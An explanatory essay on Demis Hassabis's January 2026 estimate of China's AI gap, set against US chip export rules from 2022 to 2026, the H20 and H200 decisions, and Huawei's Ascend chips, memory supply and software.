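# US chip export controls, China's computing shortage and Demis Hassabis's January 2026 estimate of the China AI gap

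## What Hassabis said about China in January 2026

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, said that Chinese AI models were perhaps only months behind the best Western ones. The estimate attracted attention because Chinese companies were short of the specialised chips needed to build and run such models, a shortage that might have left them years behind. US export controls have required a government licence for sales of the most powerful American AI chips to China since October 2022, and the chips that Chinese companies design themselves are weaker. Some people have concluded from the apparently small gap that the controls do not work, and others that their effect has yet to show. Hassabis drew neither conclusion. He was interested in invention, and attributed China's weakness there more to mentality than to a lack of hardware.

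Hassabis worked in the field and had a stake in it. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. In January 2026 he ran the laboratory that makes Gemini, Google's family of models, which competes with those of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese companies. He gave up the post that August to concentrate on drug discovery, according to Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese retrospective on the laboratory.

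### Three versions of the estimate

Hassabis gave the most widely circulated version of his estimate on the first episode of The Tech Download, a podcast that the business broadcaster CNBC launched on Friday 16 January. He said that Chinese models were closer to Western ones than people had thought a year or two earlier, and that "maybe they're only a matter of months behind at this point" (Gülen, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months*). China was a small part of the nearly 53-minute conversation. The episode's description, in The Tech Download's *How DeepMind Plans to Reach AGI Safely*, lists topics from artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities) to science and energy, but does not mention China.

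Four days later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether his view of Chinese competition had changed since DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, startled investors a year earlier with a cheap and capable model. He said it had not really changed, and that he had thought the alarm was a massive overreaction at the time. He named ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as the most capable Chinese company and said it was "maybe only six months behind, not one or two years behind the frontier", according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). The Financial Times quoted him as saying "six months or so". In an interview with Mike Allen of Axios from about the same period, he said the American lead was a matter of months, not years, according to TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*.

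These statements are roughly consistent, since "a matter of months" could mean anything from two to eleven, and six falls near the middle of that range. However, on the podcast Hassabis was speaking of Chinese models in general, while in Davos he meant the strongest Chinese companies, which will always look closer to the frontier than the rest. He also qualified all three statements with "maybe" or "or so", and he named no test on which he had compared the models. His estimate is useful as the impression of a well-informed rival, but the exact figure deserves little weight until it is compared with measurements.

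### What a gap in months measures

The frontier means the most capable models at a given date, so it moves whenever someone builds a better one. A gap in months is the time between an American model reaching some level of ability and a Chinese model reaching the same level. If a US model first manages a certain kind of programming task in January and a Chinese model first manages it in July, the gap on that task is six months. The faster the frontier is moving, the greater the difference in ability a six-month gap represents.

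A gap of this kind can also stay the same indefinitely. If Chinese laboratories reach every new level six months after the Americans, they are improving at the same rate and never catching up. Some of the coverage missed this. TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported Hassabis as suggesting that the gap would close in a matter of months, and Neowin's *Google AI chief warns China is only months behind Western models* described China as "potentially reaching the frontier within just a few months". Hassabis was describing how far behind the Chinese models were. He did not say when they would catch up, and his accompanying doubts about invention hardly suggest that he had a date in mind.

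Chips matter here because they supply compute, the computing power available to train and run AI models. A model begins as a vast set of adjustable numbers, and training changes them repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. For a leading model, this keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or perform a task, and it needs more compute as the number of users and the length of the answers grow. Training and inference compete for chips even at a company as rich as Google. "You've also got to balance serving with training," Hassabis told Semafor, where "serving" means inference for customers. *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he added that memory chips were the scarce part just then and that it would probably be something else tomorrow.

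A company short of chips can therefore either train a smaller model or train the model it wanted and make its customers wait. Hassabis's estimate concerns only how good the models are. A Chinese company could be six months behind in model quality and much further behind in how many people it can serve.

### The mentality explanation

Hassabis said that Chinese laboratories were close and had shown they could catch up. He questioned whether they could also "innovate something new, like a new transformer", that went past the frontier. "I don't think that's been shown yet," he said.

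The transformer is a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. It lets a model compare all the words in a passage with one another at once, whereas the leading earlier designs processed text in order. This made it practical to train models on very large amounts of text using many chips in parallel. ChatGPT, Gemini and most other large language models (programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece) are based on the transformer.

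Hassabis attributed the lack of a Chinese equivalent to a "mentality issue" rather than to restricted access to technology, according to the podcast remarks quoted in Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026). He said that work at the frontier takes world-class engineers and that China "definitely has that", but he estimated that scientific invention is about 100 times harder than copying. The figure should not be taken literally, but the distinction between invention and copying is sound.

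A laboratory that copies an idea already knows it can work, and can often learn roughly how from papers, released products or people who have changed employers. Inventing something new also means funding all the ideas that fail. That takes money that does not depend on the next product and managers who will tolerate years of failure, and extra chips do not give a company that patience. Hassabis called DeepMind a "modern day Bell Labs", after the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, whose scientists won a string of Nobel Prizes, and contrasted its "exploratory innovation" with merely "scaling out what's known today". In Davos he said that it would be a mistake to fund only research that pays off in the next product.

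The history of the transformer supports Hassabis's case more than he seems to have noticed. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) and trained the larger of their models in three and a half days on eight Nvidia chips. Any serious Chinese laboratory could have afforded that experiment then, and could afford it now. If the next idea of the same importance takes as little computing to test, a shortage of chips is a poor excuse for Chinese laboratories not having found it.

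Some support also comes from the Chinese side. In Huxiu's retrospective, a writer who works at a Chinese AI laboratory concedes that Chinese laboratories are following a path DeepMind opened and that much of their work pays tribute to DeepMind or imitates it. This is one person's farewell to a man he admires, but I give it more weight than I otherwise would because he works at the kind of laboratory Hassabis was describing.

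How much the missing breakthroughs matter depends on what AGI requires. In the Axios interview, Hassabis expected AGI to need one or two more advances on the scale of the transformer, and a country that only follows would have to wait for others to make them. But in Davos he gave 50-50 odds that existing methods, scaled up and with some tweaks, would be enough. If they are, the kind of invention he had in mind matters less and the amount of compute matters more. His own odds therefore imply that chips could play a large role, whatever role he thought they had played in the past.

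Hassabis's test is also very hard to pass. He told Chang that Google and DeepMind had made about 90% of the breakthroughs the modern industry relies on. If so, most American laboratories fail the test too, yet several of them were at the frontier. OpenAI, for example, used Google's transformer to build ChatGPT and overtook Google. According to Huxiu's account, ChatGPT's release in November 2022 sent Google into a hurried response, and Hassabis himself spoke in Davos of the hard work of getting Google's models back to the state of the art. Chinese laboratories might also overtake their rivals without producing a breakthrough like the transformer.

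Mentality and hardware may not be separate causes. When Hassabis talked to CNBC in February 2026 about the worldwide shortage of memory chips, Business Insider's *Google Deepmind CEO says the memory shortage is creating an AI* quotes him as saying: "You need a lot of chips to be able to experiment on new ideas." He was not talking about China, but the point applies more strongly there than at Google. A laboratory with few chips will be inclined to use them on methods that it knows will work, which looks like a lack of curiosity from outside. The original transformer needed little compute, but that is only a partial answer, since an idea that looks good in a small experiment may fail in a large one, and finding out takes compute. Hassabis may still be right that Chinese laboratories are too cautious, but the absence of breakthroughs cannot show whether temperament or scarcity made them so.

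Hassabis attributed the missing breakthroughs to mentality. That would not explain the six-month gap well, because a reluctance to invent need not slow down a laboratory that is copying. His claim therefore leaves open whether more chips would shorten the gap and whether fewer would lengthen it, so it is not a judgment on the export controls. Even the contrast between mindset and technological barriers comes from Gülen's paraphrase; the sentences he quotes from Hassabis at that point are about engineering and invention. Stellar Moments goes further, reporting that Hassabis does not see export controls as the main bottleneck, given what DeepSeek achieved without the best Nvidia hardware. No quotation supports this, and it fits badly with his remarks at Davos, where he said that some of DeepSeek's claims about how little compute it had used were exaggerated because it had relied on Western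 models.

### How chips entered the story

CNBC's written report did much to link the estimate to the chip shortage. According to Gülen, it opens with the "matter of months", mentions DeepSeek's success with less advanced chips, and cites Alibaba and the start-ups Moonshot AI and Zhipu as further signs of Chinese strength. It then covers Hassabis's doubts about invention, followed by a remark from the previous year by Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, that the Americans were "way ahead on chips" while the Chinese were "right there on AI models".

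The hardware gets its own passage only after this. It covers the US ban on exports of Nvidia's leading chips, the White House's signals that it might allow sales of the H200, a good Nvidia chip though not the best, and Huawei's inferior alternatives. Two gloomy forecasts for China follow, from the fund manager Richard Clode and Alibaba's Lin Junyang, who both pointed to America's superior computing infrastructure. Hassabis's explanation, that the gap comes from mentality, appears after these forecasts. Clode and Lin had made their comments the week before, on other occasions, and were talking about the future of the gap, which his explanation does not address. But the order makes him seem to have heard their argument about infrastructure and rejected it.

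TechCentral.ie kept the same order three days later, and credited Hassabis with the list of Chinese companies that Gülen gives as background. Other outlets shortened the story so much that readers could no longer tell his remarks from the background. Neowin wrote that he had revealed China was closing the gap "despite chip bans", and took the small gap as a sign that the country was managing to keep up. investingLive's *China just months behind US AI models, DeepMind CEO says* (2026) put his estimate in the same bulleted list as the claims that export controls still constrained China and that the two countries might diverge later as American infrastructure grew. A reader of Neowin would conclude that the controls were failing, and a reader of investingLive that they were about to have an effect, though Hassabis said neither in the remark that both outlets reported.

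Something similar happened in Davos. Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI's Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026) opened with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, comparing AI chips to nuclear weapons, then went straight to Hassabis's view that China was just months behind. The two men shared a stage that week, and chip sales to China came up, but the World Economic Forum transcript shows that the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, put that question to Amodei. He answered that refusing to sell the chips was among the most useful things the United States could do. Hassabis brought up the US-China rivalry in the same session to argue for minimum safety standards across borders and perhaps a slower pace of development.

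Hassabis works for Google, which gives some reason for care with both his estimate of the gap and his judgement of Chinese mentality. Google competes with ByteDance and Alibaba and prides itself on its inventions, so ranking invention far above imitation suits it. In judging Chinese mentality, Hassabis was also comparing other people's laboratories with his own. His estimate of the gap is more believable. Google makes its own AI chips, called TPUs, and uses them alongside Nvidia's, so it has much less to gain from Nvidia's sales to China than Huang, who had an obvious commercial reason to tell Washington that the Chinese were already level on models. Hassabis had no such reason to make the gap look small, and by putting it at months he was admitting that his competitors were close.

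## What US rules let China buy in January 2026

On 15 January 2026, the day before CNBC released its interview with Hassabis, a US rule began allowing American exporters to apply for licences to sell Chinese companies the H200, an Nvidia chip one generation behind the best. Chinese companies still could not buy the newest generation, Blackwell, but they could rent Blackwell chips in data centres abroad. They could also keep using the Nvidia chips they had lawfully imported earlier, many of which Nvidia had designed to fall just under a US export limit.

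The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, sets the limits on chip exports. Twice between 2022 and 2025, BIS set a limit, Nvidia designed chips that complied with it, and BIS tightened it. These chips matter to the gap Hassabis described because Chinese companies have trained their models overwhelmingly on American hardware, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tight controls.

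### From the A100 to the H800

In late August 2022 the US government told Nvidia to stop selling two chips to China and Russia without a licence: the A100, then the main chip used in AI laboratories, and the H100, which was about to replace it. Nvidia warned that it could lose up to $400 million in sales, Fortune (2022) reported. On 7 October BIS issued a general rule that had much the same effect and also restricted exports of the machines that make advanced chips. Chris McGuire, a technology specialist quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*, describes the policy from then on as keeping "as large of a lead as possible" over China in AI.

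According to Converge Digest, the limit covered a future Nvidia chip only if the chip roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its links to other chips. Link speed matters because the thousands of chips that train a large model must exchange results after every step, and chips with slow links spend part of their time idle.

A chip with a fast processor and slower links was therefore legal. Nvidia kept the A100's processor, cut the speed of its links from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the result in China as the A800. It then made a similar version of the H100, the H800. The slower links made work harder for Chinese engineers, but they could often limit the delays by keeping the chips calculating while data was in transit.

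### How the rules score a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that opening a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) states that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new rule, which took effect in November 2023, did not count the links and rated the processor by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

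The length matters because a chip can handle short numbers faster than long ones, though with larger rounding errors. The H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it performs about 1,979 trillion a second, and 1,979 × 8 is also about 15,800. Multiplying by the length thus keeps a manufacturer from changing a chip's score just by quoting a different format. If the formats give different scores, the highest one counts.

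BIS set the main limit at a TPP of 4,800. The A800 had the A100's processor and scored about 5,000, so it was now over the limit, and the H800 was far over it. BIS would by default refuse a licence to sell either chip in China.

Chipmakers could also evade a limit on a chip's total score by splitting one large chip into several small ones and selling more of them. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which divides the TPP by the area of the processor in square millimetres. Cutting a chip into four equal pieces leaves each with a quarter of the TPP but the same density. A data-centre chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 could fall under the strictest controls if its density was 5.92 or more. In a middle band below the strictest controls, a company could sell to China if it notified BIS and BIS did not object within 25 days. This band covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400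 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia responded with the H20, which belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H100 and H200 but performs only about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That gives it a TPP of 148 × 16, or 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. The Hopper processor covers about 814 square millimetres, so the H20's density is about 2.9, just under the 3.2 threshold. To stay within the rules, Nvidia was in effect selling a large, expensive chip with most of its computing power missing.

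### What processing power and memory are for

The H20's score made it look weak, but the formula left out memory. MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025), published by the American arm of a Japanese bank, compares the H20 with the H200 and two Blackwell chips. The B300 was Nvidia's best AI chip at the time, and the B30A was a version Nvidia had prepared for China. Memory bandwidth is how much data can pass between a chip and its memory each second.

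| | H20 | H200 | B30A | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Hopper | Hopper | Blackwell | Blackwell |
| TPP | 2,400 | 15,800 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| Memory size, in gigabytes | 96 | 141 | 144 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth, in terabytes a second | 4 | 4.8 | 4 | 8 |
| Sale to China, mid-January 2026 | Licences in limited numbers | Case-by-case review | Barred | Barred |

The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's processing power but only a fifth more memory bandwidth, so how much better it is depends on whether the buyer wants to train models or run them.

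Training depends mainly on processing power. During training, a chip works through a lot of text at once, so each number it fetches from memory is used in many calculations, and the speed of those calculations usually limits how fast training runs. A laboratory would need about 6,700 H20s to match the processing power of 1,000 H200s. At the power ratings MUFG gives, the H20s would use more than three times as much electricity, and thousands of extra chips would have to exchange results. Training also needs high bandwidth, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) points out, but the H20's processing speed would limit training before its bandwidth did.

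Inference depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory, because a language model writes its answer one word or piece of a word at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each one. If the parameters take up 70 gigabytes, an H20 can read them about 57 times a second and an H200 about 69 times, so for a single user the H200 writes only about 20% faster, despite its much higher TPP. A company with many users can use each reading for several of them at once, which makes processing power and memory size matter more. Even so, the Institute for Progress, which has no wish to defend the chip's legality, calls the H20 highly competitive on price for some kinds of inference.

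A chip's memory size limits how large a model it can hold and how many users it can serve at once. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. Their processors are equally fast, but the extra memory lets the H200 handle about twice as much work with a model such as Meta's Llama 2 70B, which nearly filled the H100's memory.

The TPP figures exaggerate Blackwell's lead over the H200 for training. The B300 reaches 60,000 by working on 4-bit numbers, which Hopper chips cannot do. On 8-bit numbers it scores about 40,000, which is two and a half times the H200's score instead of nearly four. At the end of 2025 the institute knew of no leading laboratory training large models with 4-bit arithmetic in a way that exploited this advantage. It estimated that a Chinese company with enough H200s could build a training cluster as powerful as an American one for about 50% more money. Nvidia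 advertised Blackwell as 30 times better than the H200 at inference, but the institute put the advantage at anywhere from none to fivefold after adjusting for price and unequal test conditions.

The institute opposed H200 sales, so it had a reason to make the chip look powerful, but its best evidence does not rely on its own estimates. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly known chip clusters ran mainly on Hopper chips. American laboratories were still training leading models on the chip generation that the US government was about to let China buy.

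### The stop on the H20, and its reversal

Selling the H20 to China remained legal for about a year and a half, but BIS tightened other controls during that time. In December 2024 it restricted exports of more chipmaking tools and of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory used in AI chips. The memory restriction hurt Chinese chip designers such as Huawei, whose chips also need HBM. Chinese companies could still get HBM as part of an Nvidia H20, but could not buy it separately to use with a Chinese processor.

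In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted countries into tiers with different licensing terms and controlled exports of some models' trained parameters. China was already in the most restricted group, so the rule would mainly have changed the terms for other countries, including those where Chinese companies could rent chips. Industry and American allies protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS did not formally rescind most of it until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

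By then the administration had stopped sales of the H20. It told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that the chip needed a licence, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia expected the decision to cost it $5.5 billion, according to *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters report published by Fidelity. The H20 needed a licence because the government had begun to count memory bandwidth. It had privately told chip companies that it would restrict any AI chip above 1.1 terabytes a second, whatever its TPP, and the H20 has nearly four times that bandwidth. This limit was still missing from the published regulations in December 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations noted, so anyone reading only the regulations would have thought the H20 exempt.

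The ban on the H20 lasted about three months, until Trump agreed in July 2025 to let the chip back into China. In August the administration proposed taking 15% of the revenue. BIS then granted licences in limited quantities, but Chinese regulators officially or unofficially banned imports of the chip to favour domestic alternatives. Nvidia was also lobbying to sell China a better chip, the B30A, but Trump decided against it in November. According to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, the B30A would have had more than 12 times the H20's processing power.

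### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced on Truth Social that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal excluded Blackwell and its successor, Rubin. The post gave the US government's cut as "$25%", which a White House official confirmed meant 25 per cent, according to ARY News' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*. Trump did not say how many chips Nvidia could sell, and the conditions he gave were vague.

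Officials saw the H200 as a compromise. They thought sending no American chips would help Huawei sell its own, a person familiar with the discussions told Reuters (Pakistan Today, *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*, 2025). McGuire thought the decision effectively ended the 2022 policy. He pointed out that the United States had withheld older chips as well as new ones because a buyer with enough older chips can build a data centre that trains the most advanced models. The figures for Hopper clusters support him on that point.

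The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the exact terms in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which it filed on 13 January and published on 15 January, with immediate effect. BIS had previously reviewed license applications to export the H200 to China under a presumption of denial, meaning that it would refuse unless the applicant gave a strong reason not to. Under the new rule, it would consider each application on its merits and could still refuse. The agency expected about a hundred more applications a year.

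To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well below both limits, at about 15,800 and 4,800. The limits seem to have been chosen to fit a competitor, AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000. BIS names it alongside the H200. The B30A has slightly less bandwidth than the H200 and would meet that limit, but its TPP of 30,000 rules it out.

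BIS also required that a chip already be on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, so Nvidia could not design a new chip to sit just below the ceilings this time. Taken literally, the condition would also exclude the H20 from this route, because Nvidia made it for China, not for American customers.

The volume cap limits the combined TPP of a product sent to China and Macau to half the combined TPP of the same product that American customers have received for use in the United States, counted from its launch to the date of the application. For a single model of chip, China can receive one for every two in the United States. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimated the limit at about 890,000 chips, assuming American customers had bought a little under two million H200s and MI325Xs. The limit can rise only if American customers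 keep buying these ageing chips. 890,000 H200s have the processing power of almost six million H20s, but they are less than a third of the three million H200s that the Council on Foreign Relations had imagined China receiving in 2026 when it warned against the sales in December.

Exporters must also certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips of similar or better quality for American customers. This may be the hardest condition to meet. The Institute for Progress has argued that the H200 competes with every leading American AI chip for at least one scarce input: processor manufacturing, HBM or the packaging that joins them. If that is right, an exporter could truthfully certify H200s already in stock but would struggle to certify newly made ones. Much would depend on how strictly BIS interprets the condition.

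The security conditions cover who uses the chips after they arrive. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons work, describe the physical security of the building that will house them, and explain how the buyer screens its own customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also give BIS a list of remote users who are based in, or have parent companies in, China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran. Renters may not share the parameters of a model they train on the chips with anyone not named on the licence, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese start-up from training a model on rented H200s and then publishing it for anyone to download, which is how several of the best-known Chinese laboratories release their work. It is unclear whether BIS intended that.

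Finally, an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips match their description. The relaxed policy applies only to exports from the United States, and BIS still by default refuses shipments to China from other countries. Since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's processors, the chips must pass through the United States before going to China.

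The government collects its 25% when chips bound for China stop in the US for testing. The export rule itself contains no charge. On 14 January, the day before it took effect, Trump signed a separate proclamation that placed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) gives the H200 and the MI325X as examples and exempts chips that support the build-out of the American technology supply chain. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains that, in practice, the tariff falls on chips that enter the country but will not stay there. It applies to an H200 that stops for a laboratory test on its way to Shanghai, but not to one bound for a data centre in Texas. The White House fact sheet presents the tariff as a way to encourage American manufacturing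 and does not mention China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the administration collects the 25% on import.

When the Hassabis interview appeared, the policy was well past the White House "signals" described in Gülen's account of the CNBC report. Trump had announced it more than five weeks earlier, and McGuire wrote that the new regulation codified the announcement. But the rule was only one day old, so it could not have contributed to the gap that Hassabis was estimating. Chinese laboratories had built the models he had in mind under the old limits. During that period, Nvidia went from selling specially weakened chips in China to losing its entire market share there, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The rule also did not guarantee that any H200s would arrive, since BIS had yet to approve the licences and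 Beijing had yet to decide how many chips it would accept.

### Old chips and rented chips

Under these rules, Chinese companies could keep using chips they had imported lawfully, because export controls apply mainly to shipments. An A800 or H800 that reached China before the 2023 rule took effect could go on training models for as long as it worked, as could an H20 that Nvidia had delivered before April 2025. These stocks delayed the effect of each new restriction.

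BIS also restricted the use of American chips in Chinese supercomputers above a certain size, including some chips that were otherwise legal to sell. In April 2025 the Institute for Progress argued that Tencent had very likely broken this rule by using H20s in a facility that trained a large model, and that the machine DeepSeek used to train its V3 model probably broke it too. Fidelity carried both claims, which rest on the institute's reading of the rules.

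Renting was the other legal source, and it offered better chips than China could buy. A Chinese company's overseas subsidiary faced the same presumption of denial as its parent if it tried to import advanced chips. It could instead pay a foreign company that owned Blackwell chips to use them over the internet. The chips never entered China or became Chinese property. The Council on Foreign Relations stated in December 2025 that US export controls allowed Chinese companies to rent American AI chips this way but not to own and operate them.

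In an October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mentioned reports of Chinese companies using restricted chips in data centres abroad, and asked cloud companies what further regulation might help. BIS did not impose a general licence requirement aimed at such rentals until November 2026. It also made claims then about the legality of earlier arrangements. Morrison Foerster, a law firm whose clients include technology companies, considers those claims open to challenge.

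## Huawei's chips compared with Nvidia's

Chinese companies could also buy AI chips designed in China. Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese designers produce, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The Ascend 910C, the chip Huawei was selling in January 2026, had specifications not far below those of Nvidia's H200. But Huawei could make only a fraction as many chips as Nvidia and needed foreign parts to make them, and the next chip on its roadmap had a lower score.

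### Specifications and roadmaps

The table compares the chips by TPP, the performance score used in the US export rules. The 910C performs about 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, so its TPP is about 800 × 16, or 12,800. Most of the figures for later Ascend chips come from *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a September 2025 speech by Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen. The Rubin Ultra figures are Epoch AI's estimates, because Nvidia was still reconsidering how much memory to give the chip.

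| Chip | Released or planned | TPP | Memory, in gigabytes | Memory bandwidth, in terabytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | 12,800 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 8,000 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 8,000 | 144 | 4 |
| Huawei Ascend 960 | Late 2027 | 16,000 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | 32,000 | Not settled | 14.4 |
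| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 15,800 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 60,000 | 288 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 140,000 | 288 | 22 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 2028 | About 150,000 | About 256 | About 31 |

Huawei does not plan to release a chip with more processing power than Nvidia's H200 until the end of 2027, when the Ascend 960 would slightly exceed it. By then, Nvidia should have been selling Rubin, which has almost nine times the 960's processing power, for about a year.

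Customers who can use 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic of the kind AI laboratories now use will get more out of the 950 than the 910C, despite the drop from 12,800 to 8,000. The 910C has no built-in support for such arithmetic, while the 950 performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and 2,000 trillion 4-bit ones. The H200 still performs nearly twice as many 8-bit operations as the 950.

### Older machines and smaller chips

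Huawei designs its chips and relies on other companies to manufacture them. TSMC made the first Ascend 910 until 2020, when the first Trump administration cut off Huawei's access to TSMC. That left Huawei with SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, which cannot buy the best lithography machines.

A lithography machine prints a circuit by projecting a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Export controls keep those machines out of China, so SMIC uses an older type whose light has a longer wavelength. SMIC can still print fine features by exposing the same layer several times with slightly different patterns, but each extra pass takes machine time and adds another chance of misalignment. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors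 into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. It expects TSMC to keep a roughly twofold lead through 2030. Xu acknowledged that mainland China would lag in manufacturing for "a relatively long time".

SMIC also has to discard many of the chips it prints. Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, so a larger chip is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, the yield (the share of chips that work) falls exponentially as the area grows. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors worked, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre chips would work at the same density of defects.

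Huawei probably made the 950's dies, or pieces of silicon, smaller to get more working ones from each wafer. A 910C contains two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950's two dies measure about 400 each. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, that change would raise the share of working dies from about 18% to 35%. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so SMIC would get about 3.3 times as many working dies from each one. Each finished chip would be weaker, but the wafer would supply about twice as much processing power. SMIC's real yields are not public, and manufacturers can still use some faulty dies by switching off the damaged parts, so the true gain may be smaller.

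Huawei depended less on SMIC's yields while it had dies from Taiwan. TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, in breach of US controls, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through Sophgo, according to Epoch AI, which describes Sophgo as a shell company. Each 910C uses two dies, so three million would be enough for 1.5 million chips. A teardown of one 910C found TSMC processor dies and South Korean memory. China's best chip in January 2026 was therefore partly foreign-made, and its specifications are weak evidence of what China could manufacture alone.

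### Memory

By 2025, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was limiting Huawei's output more than processor dies were. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* explains that HBM manufacturers must master the memory dies, the base die that routes their signals and the packaging that bonds the stack, and that Chinese companies face a different bottleneck in each. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply most of the world's HBM, and none of them may sell it to China as a separate component.

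Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks before the ban took effect. A 910C needs eight stacks of 16 gigabytes, so the stockpile would have been enough for about 1.6 million chips if Huawei had received every stack and wasted none. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by the Council on Foreign Relations, thought Huawei could obtain as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but would have enough memory to finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips. Epoch AI later put the year's production at 800,000, which suggests that stockpiled and smuggled memory supplied more chips than SemiAnalysis expected.

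Chinese manufacturers were not ready to replace foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). By October 2025, CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, had sent Huawei samples of HBM3, a generation first sold in 2022, according to DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*. Analysts placed CXMT three to four years behind the leaders. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026), published four days after the Hassabis interview, reported that technical barriers and requirements to use local suppliers were delaying CXMT's mass production. A smaller company, JHICC, was making the older HBM2e, mostly for testing and niche uses.

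Huawei designed the Ascend 950 around the HBM shortage. A language model first reads the whole prompt, a stage called prefill, then writes the answer piece by piece, a stage called decode. Prefill handles many words at once and mainly needs processing power, while decode mainly needs memory bandwidth. The 950PR version is for prefill, and probably uses ordinary low-power memory of the kind CXMT could already make in quantity. That halves its bandwidth compared with the 910C. The 950DT version is for decode and training, and uses HBM.

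### Software and the DeepSeek test

Nvidia released CUDA, its software for programming graphics chips, in 2007, and AI researchers have written most of their code for it since. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018. A program that runs well on Nvidia hardware may run slowly on Huawei's Ascend chips, or not at all, until somebody rewrites parts of it.

*Intern Lumina U2* (2026), a paper on a model that understands and generates images, describes some of that work. The developers trained the model entirely on Ascend chips, using code they had first written for graphics chips. A small compatibility layer automatically redirected the basic CUDA commands. But a widely used package for attention, the step in which a transformer compares words with one another, was not available for Ascend, so the developers had to rebuild the parts of the image decoder that depended on it. They also rebuilt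 the code that sends each piece of text to the right section of the model. These are routine engineering tasks, but an engineer using Nvidia chips would not have to do them.

Running a finished model can take similar effort. The field study *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) looked at vLLM, a popular program for serving models to users. vLLM's Ascend version is a separate codebase that replaces large parts of the original, and some features are missing or work only in certain releases.

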